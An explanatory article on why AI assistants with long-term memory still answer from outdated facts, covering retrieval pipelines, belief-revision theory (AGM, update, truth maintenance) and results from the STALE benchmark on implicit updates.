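# Belief revision in AI assistants' long-term memory: why retrieved updates do not govern later answers

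## How an assistant's long-term memory stores, retrieves and uses facts

An AI assistant's long-term memory is the information it keeps about a user between conversations. It usually consists of short written notes, or stretches of old chat, in a database outside the language model. When a user mentions a new job, software saves a note about it and adds that note to the model's input weeks later, when it looks relevant. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Facts about people go out of date, and an assistant can save a new fact, retrieve it when it is relevant, and still base its answer on the old one.

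*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks what gear to buy. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball the day before and asks how to recover. They then ask for a commute plan for the week. An assistant with both remarks in memory may well propose a bike route, which a friend who had heard them would not do.

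The note about cycling has become a *stale memory*, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is. The message about the leg is the *updated evidence* that made it stale. A *belief* is a claim about the user that the assistant treats as true in its answers. The term doesn't imply that the assistant is conscious. Memory and belief can differ because the database can hold both notes at once, while a commute plan has to either include the bike or leave it out.

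### From a message to an answer

Most memory systems do four things:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads the conversation and writes out the facts worth keeping, such as "The user cycles to work every day."
2. **Store.** Software files each fact, sometimes after comparing it with what is already there.
3. **Retrieve.** When the user asks something new, a search picks out a handful of entries.
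4. **Answer.** A language model, the *reader*, receives the question together with those entries and writes the reply.

The first two steps happen at *write time* and the last two at *read time*. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the same work into three stages, combining extraction and storage into one called indexing.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that developers can add to their own assistants. For each new exchange, the system gives a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) a running summary of the conversation and the last ten messages, and the model extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system retrieves the ten most similar memories from the database and gives them to the model along with the candidate. The model then picks one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete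 a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing.

The system adds the cycling remark as a new memory. After the accident, the candidate fact is something like "The user broke a leg playing basketball." The ten most similar memories are probably about sport and health, and may not include the cycling note. The model can compare the two only if the note is retrieved, and even then it has to infer that a broken leg rules out cycling, because neither sentence explicitly contradicts the other. It's also unclear which operation would be right, since deleting the cycling note would lose something true about the user, who may cycle again in the spring.

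"Similar" has a technical meaning in all this. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, in such a way that texts on related subjects get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a query $q$ and a memory $m$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

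*Similarity search* computes this score for the stored entries and returns the $k$ entries with the highest scores, the *top-k*. Wu and colleagues mostly used the top five or ten. The limit exists because processing text takes time and money, and because every model has a *context window*, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

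Instead of searching a memory, an assistant can give the model the whole chat history. Context windows have grown a great deal, and Chhikara and colleagues listed sizes from 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 to at least 10 million for Google's Gemini. They still gave two reasons for keeping a separate memory. The history of a relationship that lasts for months will exceed any window, and real conversations change topic, so one remark about diet can be buried under hours of talk about programming. Wu and colleagues measured how much irrelevant history reduces accuracy. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 87.0% of their questions correctly when given only the relevant sessions, and 60.6% when given a full history of about 115,000 tokens. Newer models handle long inputs better, so the size of that gap is out of date.

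### Why the old entry stays

The simplest reason outdated facts persist is that many systems add new entries without changing or deleting old ones. In an example from *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), the system stores a new entry moving a project deadline to April 20 but keeps the earlier entry for March 15. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared memory systems and found that append-only stores and popular fact-extraction plugins both struggled to overwrite the right entry. Systems that stored facts as a graph of linked entities handled updates most reliably.

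Some systems can revise stored facts as well as add new ones. *LEDGER* (2026) compares four well-known designs of this kind. In MemGPT, the model edits its own memory through function calls. In A-MEM, it rewrites and links notes over time. Zep keeps a graph that records when each fact was true, and uses a model to look for contradictions. Mem0 has the add, update and delete operations described above. In all four, a language model decides when a new fact supersedes an old one.

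That description of Mem0 fits its 2025 design. In April 2026 the company removed the update and delete operations. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwrites sometimes erased key details of the original fact, and deletions removed information that mattered later. For example, the company notes that a user who has moved from New York to San Francisco may still ask about their old neighborhood, and a system that no longer stores New York cannot help. Under the new design both facts stay in the database, and Mem0 relies on retrieval ranking to put current information higher, according to its documentation.

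A system that overwrites old entries cannot recover from a wrong decision, as *MoM* (2026) points out. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for outdated facts in memory, audited a system that replaced an old entry whenever a new one was similar enough. Over 995 events, the system overwrote 482 times, and 73 of those overwrites destroyed an unrelated fact. Twenty-six facts had no surviving entry.

So the old entry often stays, for defensible reasons, and the search has to tell old from new. Similarity search is badly suited to this. A query such as "Where does the user live?" names a topic but not a value, so it matches the entries for Seattle and Portland about equally well, and which one ranks first is close to chance. In *StaleBench*, with a store that kept every version, cosine search ranked the current version first only 46.4% of the time, roughly what a random pick among the versions would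 give. But the current version was in the top five 98.5% of the time, so the assistant usually gets the current fact along with older versions.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) argues that no similarity threshold, however strict, can separate an entry that restates a stored fact from one that contradicts it. Designers who want *supersession*, where the system marks or replaces an old entry because a newer one has taken its place, therefore add another signal. *MEMOIR* (2026) considers a pair of entries only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85 and a simple word-level detector flags a negation or contradiction. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* breaks facts into subject, relation and object, and retires the old object when the same subject and relation get a new one. Either method could plausibly catch a change of home city. Both would probably miss the broken leg,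 since it shares little wording with the cycling note, negates nothing in it, and involves a different relation.

The reader finally receives a list of text snippets. Unless the system has marked one as superseded, nothing in the list gives the new entry more authority than the old. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* describes current facts as competing with stale ones "on equal terms", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the same problem with two deadlines and no way to tell which was valid when. Dates help with deadlines, and Wu and colleagues always sorted retrieved items by date for this reason. Dates help much less with the cyclist, because the reader can see that the accident came after the remark about the bike but must still infer that the two are related.

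### Two ways to plan the wrong commute

If the cyclist had written "I no longer cycle to work," that would have been an *explicit update*, a change the user states outright. The broken leg is an *implicit update*. The new message never mentions or denies the old fact, so the system has to infer the change. Chao and colleagues define this condition formally. Implicit updates are harder to handle at every step. At write time, the wording contains no contradiction for a system to detect. At read time, a request for a commute plan is much closer in topic to the note about cycling to work than to a note about an injury.

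Suppose the system retrieves only the two or three best matches, and the broken leg is not among them. The reader plans a bike route because it never received the updated evidence. This is a *retrieval failure*. Now suppose the system retrieves ten entries, including both the commute and the broken leg, and the reader still plans a bike route. This is a *failure after retrieval*. The user sees the same bad plan in both cases, but better search would fix only the first.

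The rest of the evidence bears on why failures happen after retrieval and how to tell them apart from retrieval failures when the answers look alike.

An obvious first step is to log what the reader received. Wu and colleagues made an early count of this kind, using three readers and ten retrieved items per question. They reported that the reader answered wrongly after correct retrieval on 15% to 19% of all questions. The shares in their chart suggest a wider range, 13% to 25%. The three readers shared one retriever, so their retrieval rates should match, and they match only if the chart is interpreted this way. By either estimate, about half of all errors followed successful retrieval. The count covers every type of question in the benchmark, so it presumably mixes stale answers with miscounted items and muddled dates.

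A retrieval score is not a substitute for checking the final answer. *StaleBench* re-sorted retrieved entries by timestamp, which raised the share of searches that ranked the current fact first by 46 percentage points. However, one of its two reader models did worse on the final task than it had without any fix.

When the whole history fits in the context window and is given to the model, the updated evidence is always in the input, so every outdated answer counts as a failure after retrieval. The model may have missed the one relevant sentence among 115,000 tokens, or it may have found the sentence but failed to infer what follows from it. To tell these failures apart, a test has to control what else is in the input.

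### What the tests before 2026 measured

For some years, LoCoMo was the standard test of conversational memory. To build it, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024) gave language models personas and timelines of life events, then had them chat in pairs over up to 32 sessions. Human annotators corrected the transcripts, which average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. Most of the questions test recall of what someone said, when something happened, or how two remarks from different sessions fit together.

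LoCoMo originally had a fifth category of question, which *RecMem* (2026) describes as an attempt to trick the model with false premises. These questions are somewhat closer to the cyclist's problem, although asking about something that never happened differs from asking about something that is no longer true. Developers tend to drop the category. Chhikara and colleagues left it out because it lacked reference answers, and *RecMem* follows what had become standard practice by using only the other 1,540 questions.

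For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues wrote 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. About 16% of these test what they call knowledge updates. In one example, the user mentions a family trip to Hawaii last month, and in a later session a family trip to Paris last week. The assistant must then name the most recent family trip. The new information often comes up in passing, while the user is asking for help with something else, so a system has to notice it. But the new value is stated explicitly, so a system that finds the sentence about Paris has the answer.

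Two details of the scoring make these questions even easier as tests of belief revision. The judge, a language model, is instructed to accept a response that repeats the old information as long as it also gives the updated answer. A system can also pass without weighing the old fact against the new one. Wu and colleagues found that in about a tenth of the correct answers, retrieval had failed by their strict criteria. Most of these were knowledge-update questions where the search had returned the new fact and missed the old one. Answering from the new fact alone is legitimate, but it leaves the model that reads the search results with no conflict to resolve.

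Mem0's April 2026 results show that a memory system can score high on knowledge updates without retiring old facts. Its add-only system scored 93.6 on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, up from 79.5 for the version that could update and delete facts. These are Mem0's own figures for its hosted service, which it ran without frontier models. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, the same system scored 65.0 on knowledge updates and 35.7 on resolving contradictions, both at one million tokens. The longer histories may explain the drop from 93.6 to 65.0, but they can't explain the gap between the two BEAM categories, since both use histories of the same size.

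LoCoMo and LongMemEval still test what they were built to test. A low score on either indicates a real problem in a memory system, but a system with a high score could still plan a bike route for someone with a broken leg. Chao and colleagues compared seven earlier benchmarks with their own. Only two, LongMemEval and FactConsolidation, tested contradictions between old and new information, and both covered only explicit ones. None of the seven tested whether an assistant gives up a belief when a change in another fact invalidates it, or whether it resists a request that assumes the outdated fact.

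## Theory: what revising a belief requires

In the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists began to formalize the old problem of giving up one belief because a different fact has changed. By the mid-1980s, this work had become a field called belief revision. Its databases held logical sentences instead of chat notes, but the cyclist's case is easy to write as logical sentences, and doing so shows what an assistant needs to know before it can drop the bike from the commute plan.

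### The smallest change that restores consistency

The dominant model, AGM, takes its name from its originators' initials. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, studied how to *contract* a set of beliefs, which removes a proposition, and how to *revise* it, which introduces one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* also describes *expansion*, which adds a sentence and removes nothing. Revision combines the other operations. To revise the beliefs $B$ by a new sentence $p$, first remove enough that $B$ no longer implies "not $p$", then add $p$:

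$$B * p = (B \div \neg p) + p$$

The result must contain $p$ and must be consistent unless $p$ contradicts itself. It should also keep as much of $B$ as possible, a principle known as *minimal change*.

Suppose $B$ contains just two sentences, "The user cycles to work" and "If the user has a broken leg, the user does not cycle to work." Together they imply that the user's leg is not broken. If the user then reports a broken leg, adding this to $B$ requires removing one of the two sentences, and minimal change permits either choice. The revised $B$ implies that the user no longer cycles to work if the first sentence is removed, or that the user cycles to work with a broken leg if the second is.

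Choosing between them requires a criterion beyond logic. The 1985 model uses a *selection function*, which picks the best of the largest subsets of beliefs that avoid the contradiction. The model then keeps the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how much they contribute to explanation and inquiry, so that general laws are kept over single facts. Revising by that ranking keeps the rule about legs and drops the belief about cycling.

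Without the rule in $B$, the sentence about the broken leg contradicts nothing, so AGM requires revision to add it and leave the rest alone. The revised beliefs include both the broken leg and the daily bike commute, just as an append-only memory would. A memory system could therefore satisfy every AGM postulate and still keep the stale belief, if nothing in it implies that a person with a broken leg can't cycle. That link has to come from general knowledge, which a language model has and a database of notes about one user usually lacks.

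### A mistaken belief or a changed world

AGM revision suits an agent that is learning more about a world that does not change. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argued that a changing world requires a different operation, which they named *update*, and that the AGM postulates "must be drastically modified" to describe it.

Aravanis (2021) works through a well-known example in *Relevance in Belief Update*. You look into a badly lit room and see that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. You then instruct a robot to put the book on the floor if it is on the table. Afterwards you know that the book is not on the table. Under AGM revision, you would combine this with what you knew before and conclude that the magazine is on the table. That conclusion would be sound if someone had told you that the object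 you saw was not the book. It is not sound here, because the object may have been the book, in which case the robot moved it and the table is now empty.

Update avoids the error by treating each possible situation separately. If the book was on the table, both objects are now on the floor. If the magazine was on the table, nothing has moved. You should conclude only that the book is on the floor. In symbols,

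$$[B \diamond p] = \bigcup_{w \in [B]} \min([p], \preceq_w)$$

where $[B]$ is the set of situations compatible with your beliefs, $[p]$ is the set in which the new information is true, and $\min([p], \preceq_w)$ picks the members of $[p]$ closest to the situation $w$.

The distinction determines whether an assistant should keep an old belief as a fact about the past. Suppose its memory lists the user's home as Seattle, and a new note lists it as Portland. If the Seattle note was a mistake, perhaps because the extraction model misread a remark about a friend, revision is right and the assistant should stop believing that the user ever lived there. If the user moved, it is still true that they lived in Seattle last year. The new note may be worded the same way in both cases.

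Dating stored facts makes changes in them easier to handle. Katsuno and Mendelzon's approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, pairs each sentence with a time, so the memory holds "lives in Seattle, March" instead of "lives in Seattle". A dated sentence that was true stays true even if the person later moves, but the date doesn't show whether the person still lives in Seattle.

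Boutilier argued in *Generalized Update* that everyday messages often call for revision and update at once. If the cyclist mentions being in the third week of physiotherapy, the assistant learns both that something has changed and that any commute it planned in the past three weeks rested on a false belief.

Deciding how far a change should spread is a further difficulty. Aravanis proves that some operators satisfy all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates and still imply that the magazine has moved onto the table. The proposed remedy is a rule that new information must not change beliefs irrelevant to it. The rule's effect depends on how relevance is tested. In the cyclist example, the injury and the commute share no vocabulary, so a test based on wording alone would leave the outdated note unchanged. Aravanis adjusts the rule to account for causes, which partly addresses the problem of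 working out a change's indirect effects, known in AI as the ramification problem.

### Recording what a belief rests on

If two people believe the same things for different reasons, the same news should affect them differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Abe believes the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy, and separately believes that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Both then learn that the party opposes the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

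*From Doyle to AGM* (2026) points out that AGM belief sets have no internal way to mark which beliefs derive from others. Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance systems*, from 1979, do track this. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI memory. They explain that a truth maintenance system records a justification for each conclusion. When a justification loses its support, the system relabels the conclusion from "in" to "out", then follows the recorded links to whatever depended on that conclusion.

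Most assistants' memories don't record which notes depend on others. A store might hold "cycles to work", "leaves home at 8:15" and "showers at the office" as three separate notes, even though the second and third may be true only because of the first. A system that recorded the dependence could withdraw all three when the user stopped cycling.

The links still have to connect each belief to the right supports. If the only recorded support for "cycles to work" is that the user once said so, the broken leg doesn't remove it, because the user did say so. The system would need to record, as a second support, the assumption that the user is physically able to ride. The belief also depends on the bike not having been stolen, the office not having moved and the user still having the job. Nobody can list every such condition in advance, a difficulty that AI researchers call the qualification problem.

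### The user as a hidden state

Chao and colleagues bring these ideas to chat assistants by treating the user as something the assistant never observes directly. A user has a set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$, such as health, location and means of commuting. At time $t$ each attribute $a$ has a value $v_t(a)$, and all the values together make up the user's state:

$$S_t = \{v_t(a) \mid a \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

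The assistant sees only messages, which people write when they want something. Each message reveals a few attributes of the user, often indirectly. This view of memory borrows from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and produces noisy observations. It treats a memory entry as evidence about the user at one moment, so the assistant has to infer the user's present state from scattered entries.

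An implicit update creates what Chao and colleagues call an *implicit conflict*. Let $m_o$ be the old message, $v_o(a)$ the value it supported, $m_n$ the new message and $\mathcal{K}$ general knowledge about the world. Their definition has two conditions. The first is *belief incompatibility*:

$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

Given what is generally known about the world, the new message implies that the old value no longer holds. The second condition is *non-explicit invalidation*:

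$$\neg\exists j \; \big(o < j \le n \;\wedge\; \text{Cancels}(m_j, v_o(a))\big)$$

The second condition is that neither the new message nor any message between it and the old one explicitly cancels the old value with words like "I no longer" or "actually, I now". The broken leg example meets both conditions, while "I no longer cycle to work" meets only the first.

The $\mathcal{K}$ in the first condition plays the same role as the rule about broken legs in the AGM example. How much the assistant must draw from $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the type of conflict.

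In a *same-attribute conflict*, which Chao and colleagues call Type I, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The assistant has to recognize that the second message is about where the user lives, and that people usually live in one city at a time. It then has a new value to replace the old one.

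In a *propagated conflict*, their Type II, the new message changes attribute $b$, which constrains a different attribute $a$. The broken leg changes the user's physical condition, which rules out the bike commute. The assistant has to infer the link between the two attributes, and it may not know what should replace the old value. It can't tell from the leg message whether the user will take the bus, get a lift or work from home.

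### How far one message should move a belief

The definition treats the conflict as strict implication, although most everyday evidence only shifts probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. With invented numbers, suppose the assistant starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the user will cycle to work this week, and that the message about the leg is 50 times likelier from a user who won't cycle than from one who will. Writing $c$ for "cycles this week":

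$$\frac{P(c \mid m_n)}{P(\neg c \mid m_n)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)} \times \frac{P(m_n \mid c)}{P(m_n \mid \neg c)} = \frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{9}{50}$$

The probability falls from 90% to 9/59, or about 15%. With a factor of 10 instead of 50, it would fall only to 47%, so the conclusion depends on how strong the message is as evidence about cycling.

The message about the leg changes neither the request "plan my commute" nor the old cycling note, so the similarity between them stays the same. A search engine that ranked the note first for its similarity before the accident will give it the same high score afterwards.

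An assistant also needs to decide how to act on a 15% chance that the user can't cycle. A bus route only slightly inconveniences a healthy cyclist, while a bike route is useless to someone in a cast, so the assistant should leave out the bike or ask first. The same 15% would not justify telling the user that they have given up cycling for good.

### Beliefs that come back

When a user who normally cycles to work breaks a leg, the assistant should stop believing that they are cycling this week but keep the belief that they normally cycle, because it will need that belief again once the leg heals. Deleting the cycling note is a poor model of this revision because it would remove both beliefs.

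The same arithmetic applies here. Suppose that fourteen weeks after the accident there is an 80% chance that the leg has healed well enough to ride, and that this user cycles in nine weeks out of ten when healthy. The chance of cycling this week is then about $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72%, ignoring the slim chance of riding on an unhealed leg. The belief that the user cycles has become likely again without any new message. A system that deleted the note at the time of the accident can't make this estimate, because it no longer has the 90% figure.

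When Chao and colleagues built their benchmark, they used a language model to estimate the latest date at which each new fact would still affect the answer. A stated duration sets that date, as when a user will be in a leg cast for "at least six more weeks", while a move to another city counts as lasting far into the future. They set each test question within the period when the new fact still applies. This keeps the correct answers clear, but it means the benchmark never tests whether an assistant returns to a suspended belief after that period ends.

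Under AGM's *recovery* postulate, if you remove a belief and later add it again, you should regain everything you lost along with it. This works for someone who briefly thinks they have lost the dollar in their pocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a case where it fails. You read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book was a novel, so you stop believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells you that she did have a child. You should believe the source, but you have no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

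The healing leg is like the dollar, since the evidence for the user's habit was good all along. If the user had sold the bike in the meantime, recovery would not be enough to restore the belief that the user commutes by bike. A memory system therefore has to keep both the belief and the reason it stopped relying on it. A truth maintenance system does this naturally by recording that the belief depends on the assumption that the user is fit to ride. It withdraws the assumption and the belief after the accident, then restores the assumption after recovery, along with the belief if its other supports still hold.

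Even if the user never rides again, the assistant still needs the old entry to answer questions about the past, as with the New York address in Mem0's example. Wang and colleagues state the principle as "retraction is not deletion".

### Where the theory runs out

Some examples that fit the formal definition are weaker conflicts than its notation implies. Chao and colleagues illustrate a propagated conflict with a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. They take this to invalidate the belief that the user lives in Portland, but the user may be on holiday in Arizona. If the odds were 20 to 1 that the user still lived in Portland, and someone who had moved away were ten times as likely to send the scorpion message as someone who hadn't, the odds after the message would still be 2 to 1 in favor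 of Portland.

Dropping a belief that still holds is *over-revision*, and an assistant that reacted to every hint of change would do it constantly. The scorpion shows that the user is probably not in Portland today, which is enough reason to stop recommending Portland restaurants for tonight, but it does not show that they have moved. The best response is closer to contraction, which *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes as removing a belief without asserting its negation. The assistant would stop assuming that the user lives in Portland without concluding that they have left. Chao and colleagues' reviewers rejected test cases that depended on "loose logical association", but deciding which associations are too loose remains a matter of judgment.

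AGM also gives new information complete priority over old, one of several criticisms that *From Doyle to AGM* collects. Chat users joke, write fiction and ask questions on behalf of friends, so an assistant shouldn't always believe the latest message. Logicians have developed alternatives, such as *semi-revision*, which accepts a new sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. The assistant must then work out whether the new sentence or the existing beliefs deserve more trust.

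Another criticism is that the original postulates place almost no constraints on repeated changes. A user may break a leg, recover, buy a car and then move house. The STALE benchmark doesn't test repeated changes either, since each case contains only one. Chao and colleagues list the absence of repeated updates and gradual drift among its limitations.

The larger limit of these accounts is that they describe what a correct system would compute but don't explain why a language model given both notes plans a bike ride. AGM assumes an agent that already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this idealization by interpreting a belief set as what someone is *committed* to believing, which is usually more than they work out. In those terms, a reader that has both notes and knows about broken legs is committed to leaving out the bike, so its failure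 is one of performance. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, because almost any current language model will answer no if asked whether someone with a freshly broken leg can cycle to work. When the same model plans the bike ride, either it did not apply that knowledge to the request or something else in its input outweighed it.

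## Open-answer tests: the STALE benchmark

Chao and colleagues published the STALE benchmark in May 2026. It measures how often a model that has received both the old and the new fact still answers from the old one. It contains 400 invented cases, 200 with a same-attribute conflict and 200 with a propagated conflict. For each case, the model answers three questions in its own words, and a second model grades the answers.

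### How a case is made

Chao and colleagues started from a list of 104 user attributes, such as bedtime, means of commuting, pets, debts and political leaning. For each attribute, Qwen3.5-Plus invented a person and wrote a remark they might make, such as that they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. GPT-5.2 then wrote a later remark by the same person that made the first one out of date. In the cycling example, the person complains that their leg cast has to stay on for at least six more weeks. The later remark could not use phrases such as "instead of" or mention anything from the earlier one.

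For propagated conflicts, GPT-5.2 had instructions to write like a mystery novelist, planting clues in casual dialogue that overturn an established fact "without the reader immediately realizing it". These cases are therefore hard to notice by design, which matters when interpreting their scores.

GPT-5.2 also checked that both remarks in each pair were plausible, that they conflicted, and that the conflict was implicit. At least one member of the research team then reviewed each case and accepted, edited, relabeled or rejected it. The reviewers rejected pairs if the new remark was too weak to overturn the old one, or overturned it too openly.

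Models then expanded each remark into a short conversation in which the user mentions it while asking for help with something. Chao and colleagues placed the two conversations, in order, among 48 unrelated ones from LongMemEval. The resulting history averages 593 turns and about 152,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Another model screened the conversations after the old remark and removed any that might contradict it or add to the story, so only one conversation in the history reveals the change.

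### Three questions about one change

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the three questions for each case. In the cycling example, they are:

- A *state question*, which asks directly whether the old fact still holds: "does the user still commute to the office by bike?"
- A *stale-premise request*, which takes the old fact for granted. It mentions that the user enjoys the daily bike commute and asks for a new scenic route to work tomorrow.
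- A *dependent task*, which mentions neither fact but requires the new one. The user has to attend a meeting at the office tomorrow morning and asks for the best way to get there.

Chao and colleagues call these State Resolution, Premise Resistance and Implicit Policy Adaptation. The first two refer to "the user" in the third person, as if someone else were asking, and only the dependent task is in the user's own voice. This matters for the stale-premise request because if the cyclists themselves asked for a scenic bike route, that would be evidence that the leg had healed, and the assistant might be right to go along with it. The same request from someone who missed the news about the leg is much weaker evidence.

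The grader, or *judge*, is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It receives both remarks, an explanation of how the new one overturns the old, and the model's three answers, and it passes or fails each answer. An answer to the state question passes if it recognizes that the old fact may no longer hold, and fails if it claims not to know. An answer to the stale-premise request passes if it challenges the premise or acknowledges the new situation. An answer to the dependent task passes only if its recommendation fits the new situation, and fails if it is too vague or generic.

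### Scores with the whole history in the input

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed when models received the full history. "State", "premise" and "task" stand for the three kinds of question, and the overall score is the average of the six columns before it. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, and the other rows are also in the paper.

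| Model | Same-attribute: state | Propagated: state | Same-attribute: premise | Propagated: premise | Same-attribute: task | Propagated: task | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
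| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

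Each of the six scores in a table row is based on 200 answers, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. The histories were too long for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so Chao and colleagues removed some unrelated conversations for those models but always kept the two relevant ones. This should have made the test slightly easier for them, so it can't explain their low scores.

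Every stale answer here is a failure after retrieval, but a low total score doesn't show whether the model overlooked the one relevant conversation or failed to apply it. Comparing results on the three questions is more informative because all three use the same history.

### Recognizing a change and acting on it

On same-attribute conflicts, Qwen3.5-27B passed 76% of the state questions but only 39% of the dependent tasks. Both figures cover the same 200 cases, so in at least 37% of them the model identified the change when asked about it but failed the task that depended on it. The minimum for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 21%. Chao and colleagues conclude that a model that recognizes an outdated memory may not apply the new one.

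In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of this kind. They reran STALE's 200 propagated cases with a memory system that retrieves selected entries instead of supplying the whole history. In one case, the user says they are always asleep by 10:30 p.m. and later mentions a new evening job at a bookstore that gets them home after midnight. The landlord then offers $100 off the rent if the user locks the courtyard gate at exactly 10:15 every night. A Qwen model with ordinary retrieval had both remarks in its input. It correctly answered that the user no longer goes to bed by 10:30, and it refused to promise a 10:30 bedtime on work nights. When asked about the landlord's offer, it discussed whether it was safe to step outside at night and never mentioned that the user would be at work.

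But some models did better on the tasks than on the direct questions. On propagated conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 36.5% of the tasks and 21% of the direct questions, and GPT-5.4 passed 17% and 9%. Chao and colleagues infer from this that recognition and application rely on partly independent mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that a model can pass some of the tasks without using the update. For example, an assistant that has no information about the user might well suggest a taxi to the meeting.

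Results from Xiong and colleagues support the simpler explanation. When Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash started from an empty memory, they passed almost none of the state questions but 20% and 24% of the dependent tasks. These tests used a different judge, GPT-5.6 Terra. Lucky answers may pass less often under the original judge, which passed none of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the propagated tasks. Still, GPT-5.4's 17% is weak evidence that it used the new fact.

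The same tests allow a stricter estimate of how often models recognize a change but fail to act on it. Xiong and colleagues report how often a model passed both the state question and the stale-premise request in the same case, and how often it passed those two and the task. With ordinary retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash passed the first two in about 64% of cases, Qwen3.5-122B in 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13%. Of those cases, Gemini failed the task in about 7%, Qwen in 21% and DeepSeek in 24%. Models that both recognized the change and rejected the old premise therefore usually acted correctly, but not always.

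### Requests that assume the old fact

Stale-premise requests produced the lowest scores. On same-attribute conflicts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% on state questions but 4% on stale-premise requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% and 30%. So in at least 72% of these cases, Qwen3.5-27B correctly identified the fact as outdated when asked about it, but answered a request that assumed the fact as if it were still true.

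Part of the drop may come from how the state question is worded. Asking whether the user *still* cycles prompts the model to look for a change, and a request for a scenic route doesn't. But dependent tasks don't prompt the model to look for a change either, and Qwen3.5-27B passed 39% of them. Some of those passes may have been lucky, but probably not most, so the false premise itself seems to cause much of the drop.

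The gap between pass rates on state questions and stale-premise requests depends heavily on how the test is run. In Xiong and colleagues' version with ordinary retrieval, the gap disappeared. Gemini 3 Flash passed 68% of state questions and 67% of stale-premise requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 16% of each. Given the full history on the same 200 propagated cases, the newer and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 69% of state questions but 14% of stale-premise requests.

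The two studies used different judges and gave the models different amounts of text, so it's hard to identify the cause of the gap. Retrieval alone probably doesn't explain it, because the off-the-shelf memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested also scored near zero on stale-premise requests, although those systems ran on the older GPT-4o-mini. The original judge may have been stricter, or something in the later setup may have prompted models to check the premise. Until someone runs the same models under both setups, a score of 4% or 14% is best treated as a result for one test format, not as a reliable estimate of how often an assistant would accept a false premise in everyday use.

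### Changes that spread to other facts

Propagated conflicts were harder for every model on the state questions and the dependent tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 92% to 69% on the state questions and from 71% to 55% on the dependent tasks. GPT-5.4 dropped from 35% to 9% on the state questions. The pattern was less consistent for stale-premise requests, where most scores were close to zero. The two sets of histories have almost the same average length, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

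Chao and colleagues attribute it to the extra reasoning needed to connect two different attributes. But the evidence in propagated cases may also be weaker. In the scorpion case, for example, a cautious model that did not conclude that the user had left Portland would fail the state question. The instruction to hide the clue probably produced more cases like this. STALE's scores don't separate these two sources of difficulty.

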